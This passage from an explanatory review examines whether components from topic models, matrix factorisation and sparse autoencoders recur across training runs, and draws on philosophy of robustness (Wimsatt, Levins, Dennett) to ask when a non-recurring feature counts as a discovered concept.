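Rieger and colleagues fitted LDA to these articles 10,000 times, in 100 sets of 100 runs, and chose a prototype from each set. They then compared the prototypes with each other:

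| Runs compared | Lowest average similarity | Highest average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs | 0.796 | 0.877 |
| Prototypes chosen from 10 runs | 0.842 | 0.880 |
| Prototypes chosen from 50 runs | 0.862 | 0.895 |
| Prototypes chosen from 100 runs | 0.872 | 0.902 |

The method helps most at the low end, because it avoids unusual runs. One such run, with an average similarity of 0.807, had topics on video games and terrorism that had no close counterpart in three prototypes.

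The prototype is an ordinary LDA run, so the method takes extra computing time but doesn't force a worse fit. Rieger, Jentsch and Rahnenführer (2024), in *LDAPrototype*, add that selecting a run preserves the topic assignment of every word, whereas averaging several runs would lose it. They also say that LDA remains as unstable as before.

Prototypes can agree even when the data leave a question open. In the earlier example of the two newspapers, each run might have a 60 per cent chance of grouping the trade articles with unemployment and a 40 per cent chance of grouping them with foreign policy. If the runs are otherwise alike, the prototype comes from whichever grouping is more common among them. With 50 runs, this is the unemployment grouping about nine times in ten, and with 500 runs it practically always is. Prototypes from different sets of 500 runs then agree almost perfectly, although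 the articles support that grouping no more strongly than before.

### Merging components from several runs

Biologists use matrix factorization to find gene expression programs, which are sets of genes that are active together. Cells take the place of documents, and genes take the place of words. Kotliar, Veres and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying gene expression programs of cell-type identity and cellular activity*, merge many runs in four steps:

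1. Run the factorization many times and pool the components.
2. Discard outliers that resemble few other components.
3. Cluster the rest and take the median of each cluster as a consensus component.
4. Hold these components fixed and calculate how much each cell uses each of them.

One test of consensus non-negative factorization, which combines many runs, used simulated data with 15,000 cells of 13 types. Some cells of four types also expressed an extra gene program. Single runs often split a true program in two or merged several into one, while the consensus recovered the true programs more often. When 5 per cent of the genes the consensus assigned to the extra program were wrong, it found 61 per cent of that program's genes, compared with 56 per cent for a clustering that used the true cell types.

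Merging runs can thus improve recovery as well as agreement, as long as the runs make different mistakes. It cannot remove mistakes that all the runs share. For example, Magsarjav and colleagues' LDA runs all reproduced the quirks of the same documents. In another simulation, with realistic proportions of cell types, the consensus method and the other methods all missed some rare types.

Gerasimov and colleagues built a similar pool from the features of several SAEs, adding each feature unless its cosine similarity with one already in the pool was at least 0.7. They then initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 features that had the highest reappearance rates and trained it on about 2 million more tokens.

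The new SAE had far fewer unstable features and explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. The automatic explanations of its features were slightly more accurate (0.850 versus 0.818), but it scored slightly lower on two tests of removing specific information from the network. After the same short training, an SAE built from the least recurrent features reconstructed its inputs less accurately than one that started from random weights.

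Gerasimov and colleagues also tried to improve stability by giving more weight to errors in directions where activations vary little. This reduced the share of unstable features too, but made reconstruction substantially worse. They note that the pooling result doesn't show that a single training run could be equally stable without tradeoffs.

A pooled SAE's high average stability is expected, because its starting features were chosen for stability. The evidence for those features is that each appeared in several of the original runs, which had different random starts. Pooling makes the features easier to use but adds no evidence for them.

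### Penalising large weights

Other methods change the training objective. Jedryszek and Crook add a penalty on the size of the encoder and decoder weights:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(‖E‖² + ‖D‖²)

Without the penalty, under 2 per cent of the surviving features on Pythia-70M passed the strict rule, compared with 35 per cent with it. But the penalty also eliminated about 90 per cent of the features, leaving about 1,700 of 16,384 at k = 40. The number of shared features therefore rose much less sharply than the percentage, from at most about 330 to about 600.

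Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not run the obvious test of training an ordinary SAE with 1,700 features. SAEs with the penalty often had some of the best reconstruction trade-offs on a benchmark that includes how well the language model predicts text from the SAE's output. The clearer drawback is reduced coverage, since a dictionary that has lost 90 per cent of its features may lack the one a researcher needs.

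The penalty also seemed to make features better for steering. Adding a feature's direction to the activations changed the generated text in the expected way in 13.0 per cent of trials with the penalty and 6.3 per cent without it. However, these figures leave out features without a valid explanation, and 115 of the 300 sampled features from the penalised SAE had none. Counting those as failures lowers the penalised SAE's success rate to 8.0 per cent and removes most of the improvement.

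### Putting features in a fixed order

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, extend the nested dictionaries of Matryoshka SAEs. Instead of a few groups of features, they treat every feature as its own group:

loss = p₁‖x − x̂₁‖² + p₂‖x − x̂₂‖² + …

Here x̂ₗ uses only the first l features, and the weights p add up to 1. Fixing the order of the features cannot by itself improve the usual stability scores, because these are computed by matching features regardless of order. But the nested loss can also help choose between bases of the same plane. If the first feature has to reconstruct as much as possible by itself, it tends towards the direction in which the data vary most. For an evenly filled circle, the data vary equally in every direction, so the nested loss doesn't favour any basis.

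Wang and colleagues present a theorem that the best solution consists of exactly the true features, ordered by frequency, if the data satisfy the uniqueness conditions described earlier. This seems too strong when features occur together. One example has the points (1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), with true directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), non-negative strengths and equal weight on both parts of the loss. The true dictionary has a summed error of 2, all of it from reconstructing the points with the first feature alone. Tilting the first direction about 11 degrees towards the second reduces the sum to about 1.8. The full reconstruction gets slightly worse, but the first feature alone reconstructs (1, 1) better.

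The method still worked well on artificial data with 100 true directions in 80 dimensions and five active at a time:

| SAE | Average cosine between seeds | Average cosine with the true directions | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.026 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.034 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.007 |

The results on language models were weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, the first features were more stable than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but average stability across all 4,096 features was lower and reconstruction was slightly worse.

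Shared starting weights can distort such comparisons. Wang and colleagues trained pairs of ordered SAEs on Pythia-70M, using the same starting weights but different text collections. Their features were in almost the same order, with an average cosine of 0.8, much higher than for pairs with different starting weights. The researchers suspect the later features had hardly moved during training.

### Archetypal SAEs

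Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict where a feature's direction can go. In an ordinary SAE, it can point anywhere, including places far from any real activation. In an archetypal SAE, each direction must be a weighted average of representative activations:

d = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + r

The weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. The points c are the k-means centres of the activations, and the main experiments use 32,000 of them. The remainder r allows a small departure from the average, up to a set length.

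On the vision model DINOv2, the reported average cosine similarity between runs rose from 0.542 with TopK SAEs to 0.927, while explained variance fell only from 89.5 to 89.3 per cent.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, trace this agreement to the way training starts. Fel and colleagues' published code starts the first feature at the first k-means centre, the second at the second, and so on. Every run uses the same centres, so all runs start with identical dictionaries. The TopK SAEs in the comparison started from different random dictionaries.

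Brzozowski and Chung distinguish agreement at the end of training from convergence, which they call stabilization. Runs converge if they start with different dictionaries and become more alike, which is evidence that the data favour certain directions. Runs that start with the same dictionary can agree at the end just because training changed it little, so their agreement doesn't show what the data favour.

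To test for convergence, Brzozowski and Chung trained pairs of SAEs with 4,096 features on Pythia-160M and tracked the distance between them, defined as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between nearest-neighbour features. For archetypal SAEs with the shared start, the distance stayed close to zero. With different random starts, it fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 after 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK SAEs reached 0.17.

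The archetypal constraint slowed convergence in this experiment, though Brzozowski and Chung overstate the difference when they say it halved the rate. The archetypal SAEs ended twice as far apart as those without the constraint, but still closed about 60 per cent of their initial distance.

A second experiment separated the constraint from the start. Here the distance uses optimal matching, and EV is the share of variance explained:

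| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | EV, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia | EV, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared k-means start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, shared k-means start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

An ordinary TopK SAE with the shared start agrees across runs even better than an archetypal SAE. The archetypal constraint is therefore not needed for agreement, and here it reduces both agreement and reconstruction quality. Reconstruction worsens much more on Pythia than on DINOv2, which is consistent with Gerasimov and colleagues' failure to get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text.

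A fairer test would compute new k-means centres from a new seed for every run, because k-means depends on its own starting points. The shared start is still arguably less arbitrary than a list of random numbers, since k-means derives it from the data.

The critique also has limits. The DINOv2 experiment used only images of rabbits, the language experiments used one layer of one model, and Brzozowski and Chung did not search for better settings. They also leave open whether archetypal SAEs have other advantages. In one test, Fel and colleagues used images that were each a collage of four known objects and checked whether a single feature could detect each object. Archetypal SAEs scored about 0.95 and standard ones between 0.80 and 0.83. This test measures recovery of known objects rather than agreement between runs, but the k-means start may have helped here too.

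### Why uncentred activations inflate the cosine

Brzozowski and Chung also found a problem with the similarity score. A network's activations often have a large average, so they lie to one side of the origin. Directions initialised at k-means centres share this offset, which raises the cosine similarity between them. On Pythia, subtracting the average activation reduced the average cosine between different centres from 0.362 to 0.002. On DINOv2, it fell from 0.298 to about zero.

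The offset does not have to be very large. Suppose two directions consist of a shared offset of length m and individual parts of length 1, which are perpendicular to the offset and have a cosine of c with each other. Their overall cosine is

(m² + c) / (m² + 1)

With m = 0.75, two directions have a cosine of 0.36, about the value on Pythia, if their individual parts are perpendicular. They reach the usual threshold of 0.7 if those parts have a cosine of only 0.53.

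Fel and colleagues write that they standardized their data, which would remove the offset. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or software library. The published scores may have come from other code, so it is uncertain how much the offset affected them. The objection to the shared start doesn't depend on the offset, because Brzozowski and Chung centred the activations in their own experiments.

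### Does convergence from different starts mean recovery?

Runs with different seeds can reach the same useless solution. For example, a strong enough weight penalty would shrink every feature to nothing, whatever the seed. Agreement is more convincing if reconstruction stays good and the same method recovers known features in artificial data.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, tested both with a method called ConSDL. It replaces the single-step encoder with a separate optimization for each activation x:

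minimise ½‖x − Da − b‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …), with all strengths a ≥ 0

It then re-fits the strengths of the active features to undo the penalty's shrinkage before updating the dictionary D. Like the iSAE, it also discourages features that are active together from having similar directions.

On artificial data with 3,072 to 12,288 true directions in 768 dimensions, ConSDL recovered the directions and their strengths almost perfectly in all 16 settings. Ordinary SAEs did well in the easier settings but failed when there were many directions or when some were much more common than others.

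Choi and colleagues then trained three seeds in each of 36 settings on two vision and two language models. With ConSDL, the average cosine between matched features was 0.84, and the average correlation between their activations was 0.78. These scores are 17.6 and 35.9 per cent higher than the averages of six other types of SAE, but only 1.9 and 13.3 per cent higher than the best type on each measure. ConSDL therefore improves agreement about when features are active much more than agreement about their directions. Its reconstruction was similar to that of the other SAEs, but training took more computation.

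The version with the most agreement between runs was not the best one, because many of its features were near-copies of others. On Pythia-160M, the average cosine was 0.84 without the penalty on similar directions and 0.81 with it, but without the penalty 3,191 of the 12,288 features were near-copies. On the vision model CLIP, the average was 0.85 without the penalty and 0.78 with it, and the version without it had 5,564 near-copies. Near-copies make it easier to find a match in another run, and the score fell when the researchers removed them.

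Across the artificial settings and methods, agreement between seeds correlated strongly with recovery (0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activations). This is good evidence that agreement can be a useful guide when the truth is unknown. Part of the correlation probably arises because both agreement and recovery are higher in easier settings. The runs had different random starts, so the result doesn't apply to methods whose runs share one.

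ConSDL's runs agreed less on real networks than on artificial data. Choi and colleagues suggest that real activations may contain more concepts, with more uneven frequencies, or may not be sparse sums of fixed directions.

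## Can a component that fails to recur count as a discovered concept?

In the galaxy study by Turner and colleagues, k-means with four clusters could make only one of two splits, and the random start determined which one. Neither split recurred reliably because there were too few clusters for both, so their failure to recur was not evidence that either was a mistake.

### Why a component may be missing from another run

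There are at least five possible reasons, and they have different implications for the concept:

| Reason | What it implies about the concept | What can help to check |
|---|---|---|
| The component is an artefact of one run, such as a bad local optimum | There may be no such concept | Tests on new data and interventions |
| The dictionary has too little room | The concept may be real, but the other run used the place for something else | More components |
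| The other run chose a different basis for the same subspace | The subspace may be real, but this direction in it is arbitrary | Comparing subspaces |
| The run had too little data or training | Nothing yet | More data or longer training |
| The matching rule is too strict | The concept may have recurred unnoticed | Comparing when the components are active |

A low matching score doesn't reveal which of the five cases produced it. The two SAE features for the word "yellow" that miss the usual threshold could have the same score as a feature left halfway between two unrelated concepts when training got stuck.

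With too little data, a rare concept may have too few examples for training to settle on a direction, in which case runs with different seeds will disagree. But a chance pattern in a small sample is in the data for every run, so it will probably recur across seeds until someone collects new data.

### When there are more concepts than places

Suppose a network has 1,000 real features, and an SAE has room for 300 and is equally likely to learn any of them. A feature from the first run then has a 30 per cent chance of appearing in the second. The two runs share 90 features on average, or 30 per cent of each dictionary, even though every feature in both is real. This happens to match the overlap that Paulo and Belrose found on Llama.

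Equal chances of discovery can't fully explain the Pythia results. Two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features, so if every feature were equally likely to be found in each run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1.3 per cent, would be unique to one of nine runs, compared with the observed 35 per cent.

It is tempting to conclude that 35 per cent of the features are artefacts. But very different mixtures of features fit the same two figures:

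| | Mixture A | Mixture B |
|---|---|---|
| Features that recur most | 65% of the dictionary, each with a 65% chance per run | 37.5% of the dictionary, in every run |
| Features that recur least | 35% of the dictionary, never | 62.5% of the dictionary, each with a 7% chance per run |
| Shared by two runs | 42% | 42% |
| Found in only one of nine runs | 35% | 35% |
| Found in only one of twenty runs | 35% | 16% |

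In mixture B, every feature could be real. With 32,768 places, about 12,300 common features would get a place in every run, and about 290,000 rare ones would compete for the remaining 20,500. Paulo and Belrose found that the decline seems to level off above zero, which is some evidence for features that never recur, as in mixture A. The true mixture could easily lie between A and B, and more runs would help to show where.

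Unequal competition is also plausible because SAEs allocate more features to common concepts. Song and colleagues generated data from ten groups of 80 directions, with the most common group ten times as frequent as the rarest, and trained SAEs with only 80 features. The formula they fitted to the results implies about 38 features for the most common group and one or two for the rarest.

If every feature had an equal chance of being learned, doubling the dictionary from 300 to 600 places would double the overlap to 60 per cent. But Paulo and Belrose found that wider SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their features. Mixture B correctly predicts a decrease. Doubling the width to 65,536 would lower the overlap from 42 to about 34 per cent, because nearly all the new places would go to rare features. However, wider SAEs also learn compound features like "blue square", so the number of possible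 features isn't really fixed.

### How much a match should change a belief

Bayes' rule says how much evidence should change a belief. In terms of odds, it is

odds after a match = odds before × P(match | concept) / P(match | artefact)

The last two terms are the probabilities of a match if the component is a real concept and if it is an artefact. Suppose both possibilities seem equally likely at first, and an artefact has a 2 per cent chance of a match in each new run. The table shows the resulting probability that the component is a real concept, for two kinds of concept. The inputs are invented.

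| Evidence | If such concepts recur in 50% of runs | If such concepts recur in 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Match in one new run | 96% | 71% |
| No match in one new run | 34% | 49% |
| No match in eight new runs | 0.5% | 44% |

Eight failures to recur almost rule out a concept that should appear in half of all runs, but they are very weak evidence against one that would rarely appear even if it were real. A match supports both kinds of concept, but it supports the rare kind less, because a match was unlikely even if the concept was real.

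To apply this to a real SAE, researchers would need to estimate the two probabilities. They could measure how often true features of a given frequency recur in tests with planted features, and get a rough estimate for artefacts from SAEs trained on random networks, though neither setup perfectly matches the real network.

The calculation also assumes that artefacts recur independently. Suppose that a tenth of artefacts come from something all the runs share, such as the training text or the loss, and so recur every time. For concepts that recur in half of runs, matches in two new runs would multiply the odds by only 2.5, instead of 625. Even if real concepts always recurred, no number of matches could multiply the odds by more than 10. Feature absorption may produce such shared artefacts, since a hundred seeds can all return a dog feature that stays off for labradors.

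*Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) notes that Bayesian accounts usually describe the diversity of evidence in terms of probabilistic independence. Jonah Schupbach (2018) instead proposed judging each new test by the rival explanation it could rule out. Harris sees limits to that approach when the agreement is between models, but it is useful for thinking about SAEs. Retraining an SAE with a new seed can rule out a lucky initialization as the explanation for a component, and retraining it on new text can rule out an accident of the sample, but neither can rule out a bias in the SAE's loss.

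### Robustness as a mark of the real

Philosophers of science have long debated a closely related question. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls something robust if several independent ways of detecting, measuring or deriving it agree. For example, sight and touch locate a table's edges in the same place, and Wimsatt considers this agreement the main reason to regard the table as real rather than an illusion.

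The argument depends on errors being independent. If m methods are each wrong with probability p, and their errors are independent, they are all wrong with probability pᵐ. Three such methods that are each wrong one time in ten are all wrong one time in a thousand, but if they share the same error, using three is no better than using one.

Wimsatt gives an example from evolutionary biology of models whose agreement was misleading because they shared a bias. Twelve mathematical models seemed to agree that group selection, in which evolution favours some groups over others, was rarely important. The biologist Michael Wade then found a strong effect in an experiment with flour beetles. When he re-examined the models, he found five common assumptions that were unrealistic and all worked against group selection. Every model made at least three of them.

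SAEs trained with different seeds share much more than these models did, usually including their data, architecture and loss. By Wimsatt's standard, they are closer to one instrument used repeatedly than to several instruments. Finding the same concept with another method, in another network or by intervention would be closer to detecting it in independent ways, as when we both see and touch the table.

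A filter for robustness can also remove real things. Wimsatt describes how scientists combined many pictures of Mars to reduce random noise. This made the surface clearer, but the program removed the moon Deimos as noise because it moved between pictures. The scientists knew Deimos was there, so they could adjust the program to find it. Nobody has a list of the concepts an SAE should find, so a researcher who keeps only the features that recur under one matching rule may unknowingly discard a concept that other runs represent differently.

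Wimsatt's procedure therefore requires researchers to collect the results that agree, find out under what conditions they agree, and explain the cases where they don't. For SAEs, this means finding out which of the five reasons applies before discarding a feature.

### An objection to robustness, and the reply

The biologist Richard Levins introduced the idea of robust results in 1966, for mathematical models that simplify nature in different ways. He hoped that a result they shared would not depend on any one simplification, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993, concluding that the idea "lacks proper definition" (quoted in Bycroft 2010, *Going Outside the Model*).

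Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, restates their logical argument. If several models all imply a result and at least one of them is true, the result must be true. But their agreement doesn't prove the result if all the models are false, or if nobody knows whether any of them is true. This is a serious problem for the argument from recurrence, because probably no SAE describes a network exactly.

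Levins replied that models are usually partly true. He divides each model into a core C, which all the models share, and a variable part V, which differs between them. If the core implies the result R together with V₁, together with V₂, and so on, then

C and (V₁ or V₂ or V₃ or …) imply R

If the variable parts cover all the possibilities, C alone implies R. If they cover only a wide range, Levins thinks it is reasonable to say that C usually implies R. To conclude that R is true, one also needs reason to believe C, which he insists must come from observation.

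SAE training runs with different seeds use the same network, data and training method, but start from different weights. If a feature recurs across many seeds, this is good evidence that the shared setup usually produces it. But that setup includes the assumption that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. If the assumption is wrong for some concept, as it may be for the days of the week, the runs could agree on a feature that describes the concept badly.

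The reply also clarifies that if a feature doesn't recur, the core doesn't determine it without the starting weights. That is a fact about the method, and the feature can still correspond to something in the network. Similarly, a prediction that follows from only one of ten models may still be correct, but the other nine give no reason to believe it.

Later philosophers disagree about how far robustness justifies believing that something is real. In *Robustness and reality*, Eronen distinguishes Levins's agreement between models from Wimsatt's idea that one can reach the same thing in several ways, and argues that the second can justify such a belief. Khalili similarly requires evidence from a variety of independent methods of detection. Soler, introducing a collection of essays on robustness, summarises Mieke Boon's more cautious view that agreement can make a result reliable but cannot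 make it true. On any of these views, agreement across seeds alone would be a rather weak argument for realism.

### Real patterns without a unique list

Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) instead counts a pattern in data as real if it allows a shorter description than listing the data piece by piece. The description can be imperfect, because one can list the exceptions.

Suppose an image has 1,000 dots, half of them black and half white. Listing every dot's colour takes 1,000 bits. If the dots form stripes, but a random 10 per cent have the wrong colour, a short rule for the stripes plus a list of the errors takes about 470 bits, so the stripes are a real pattern despite the errors. If a random half of the dots have the wrong colour, the rule saves nothing and the image no longer contains stripes.

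Dennett also thinks two people can see different patterns in the same data, with different errors, and that both patterns can be real if both lead to successful predictions. This fits the earlier example of two SAEs that represent a circle equally well with different directions. Both sets of directions describe the same pattern, so by this criterion, failure to recur doesn't make either set unreal.

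Usefulness is quite a permissive criterion, however. If k-means cuts a single bell-shaped cloud down the middle, knowing which half a point is in removes about 64 per cent of the variance perpendicular to the cut. The division is a useful summary, but it doesn't show that there are two kinds of point. SAEs with frozen random directions also explain much of the variance in a network's activations. We can learn little about the network from a component's usefulness unless the component does better than such alternatives.

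### A precondition, a useful decomposition or a subspace

In the 2025 version of their paper, Song and colleagues treat consistency as a prerequisite for the scientific validity of SAE features. Researchers who explain a network's behaviour as a chain of interacting features need the same features to appear when someone repeats the analysis. Recurrence also matters when the training data are private, because a company that publishes its features but not its data can at least show outsiders that the features are not specific to one run.

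Song and colleagues also point out that a canonical list of features has to be unique, so it must recur. This is right for the list as a whole, but it doesn't follow that each feature in it must recur. In the example with 1,000 features and 300 places, no run has the complete list, yet every feature it finds is real. They describe the features that differ between their overly wide SAEs as individually valid. Requiring recurrence is therefore reasonable for claims about a whole dictionary, but too strict for the claim that a single concept exists.

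Paulo and Belrose see an SAE as one useful way to divide activations into categories, which can be divided again, as "dog" can be divided into breeds. On this view, two researchers can use different dictionaries without either being wrong. But it is hard to decide what counts as useful. An SAE may help to detect sentiment without showing how the network represents it, and SAEs with random directions also do fairly well at such tasks.

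Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a subspace often recurs across runs even when the individual directions within it do not. Wimsatt notes that science often explains things that are not robust in terms of things that are, and this hypothesis does so by explaining the changing directions in terms of a stable subspace. If a model represents the weekdays as a circle, the circle would be the discovery, and the individual directions would be coordinates that the SAE happened to learn.

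Counting the shared subspace as the discovered concept is the most attractive answer when the subspace is small and has a clear meaning. It is less satisfying for GPT-2's unstable features, which spread over more than half of the available dimensions, a region too large to label usefully. Li's experiments on vision encoders also suggest that a shared subspace may not preserve what an individual feature does.

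### Finding a component and justifying it

Philosophers often distinguish how someone arrives at an idea from what justifies believing it. In 1938, Hans Reichenbach called these the context of discovery and the context of justification. The chemist August Kekulé said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream was not evidence for the structure, but other chemists could test the structure by experiment without having the same daydream.

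Like Kekulé's idea, an SAE feature found in a single run can suggest a concept, and the evidence for that concept can come from elsewhere. In everyday language, though, people say that someone "discovered" something only if it exists, so an untested feature is at most a candidate. Wimsatt adds that testing and discovering often blend into each other when the system is complex. Asking why a feature failed to recur can itself lead to a discovery, such as a subspace that several runs share.

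One way to test a candidate concept is to use it to predict new data. For example, a feature for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations appeared in only one of Paulo and Belrose's two SAEs. A researcher could keep that SAE unchanged, write down exactly what the feature should respond to, and then collect new texts, including near misses such as country abbreviations outside citations. If the feature responds as predicted, the match between feature and concept is real, even if SAEs trained with other seeds lack the feature.

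The researcher has to choose the feature before looking at the new texts. If a worthless feature has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing a test, about 33 of 32,768 worthless features will pass. A second, independent test with the same pass rate would leave only about a 3 per cent chance that any of them passes both. A striking example picked from a large dictionary is therefore much stronger evidence once it has passed a test on fresh data.

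Even if a feature predicts citations, the network may not use it, since an SAE trained on a random network can also have features that respond to particular words. To test whether the network uses the feature, the researcher has to intervene. They could remove the feature's contribution and check whether the language model gets worse at predicting citations but not other text. Removing a random direction with the same strength should have a smaller or less specific effect. The test should concentrate on text where the feature is active, because an average over ordinary text would hide the effect of a rare feature.

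A successful prediction and a specific intervention would together be better evidence for the concept than a match in another seed, which mainly rules out an accident of the starting weights. They would also come closer to Wimsatt's independent means of detection. But they can't show that the feature's exact direction is special. If the network responds linearly, adding a direction 30 degrees away still produces 87 per cent of the effect along the original direction, so many nearby directions could pass the same test.

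Evidence can support a cluster in the same way, even without a network to intervene on. Suppose one k-means run in ten finds a group of patients who respond well to a drug. A doctor could keep the centres from that run, assign each new patient to the nearest one, and check whether the same group again responds better. If it does, the group is useful for choosing treatments, even though most runs miss it. The result wouldn't show that the group has a separate disease, because any cut through a continuous range of patients might also predict the response.

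Held-out data also can't settle a disagreement between two definitions that both work. In the example of the two newspapers, a researcher could hold both models fixed and apply them to next year's articles, and each might reproduce its own earlier result about which paper writes more on the economy. The researcher would still have to decide whether "the economy" includes trade.
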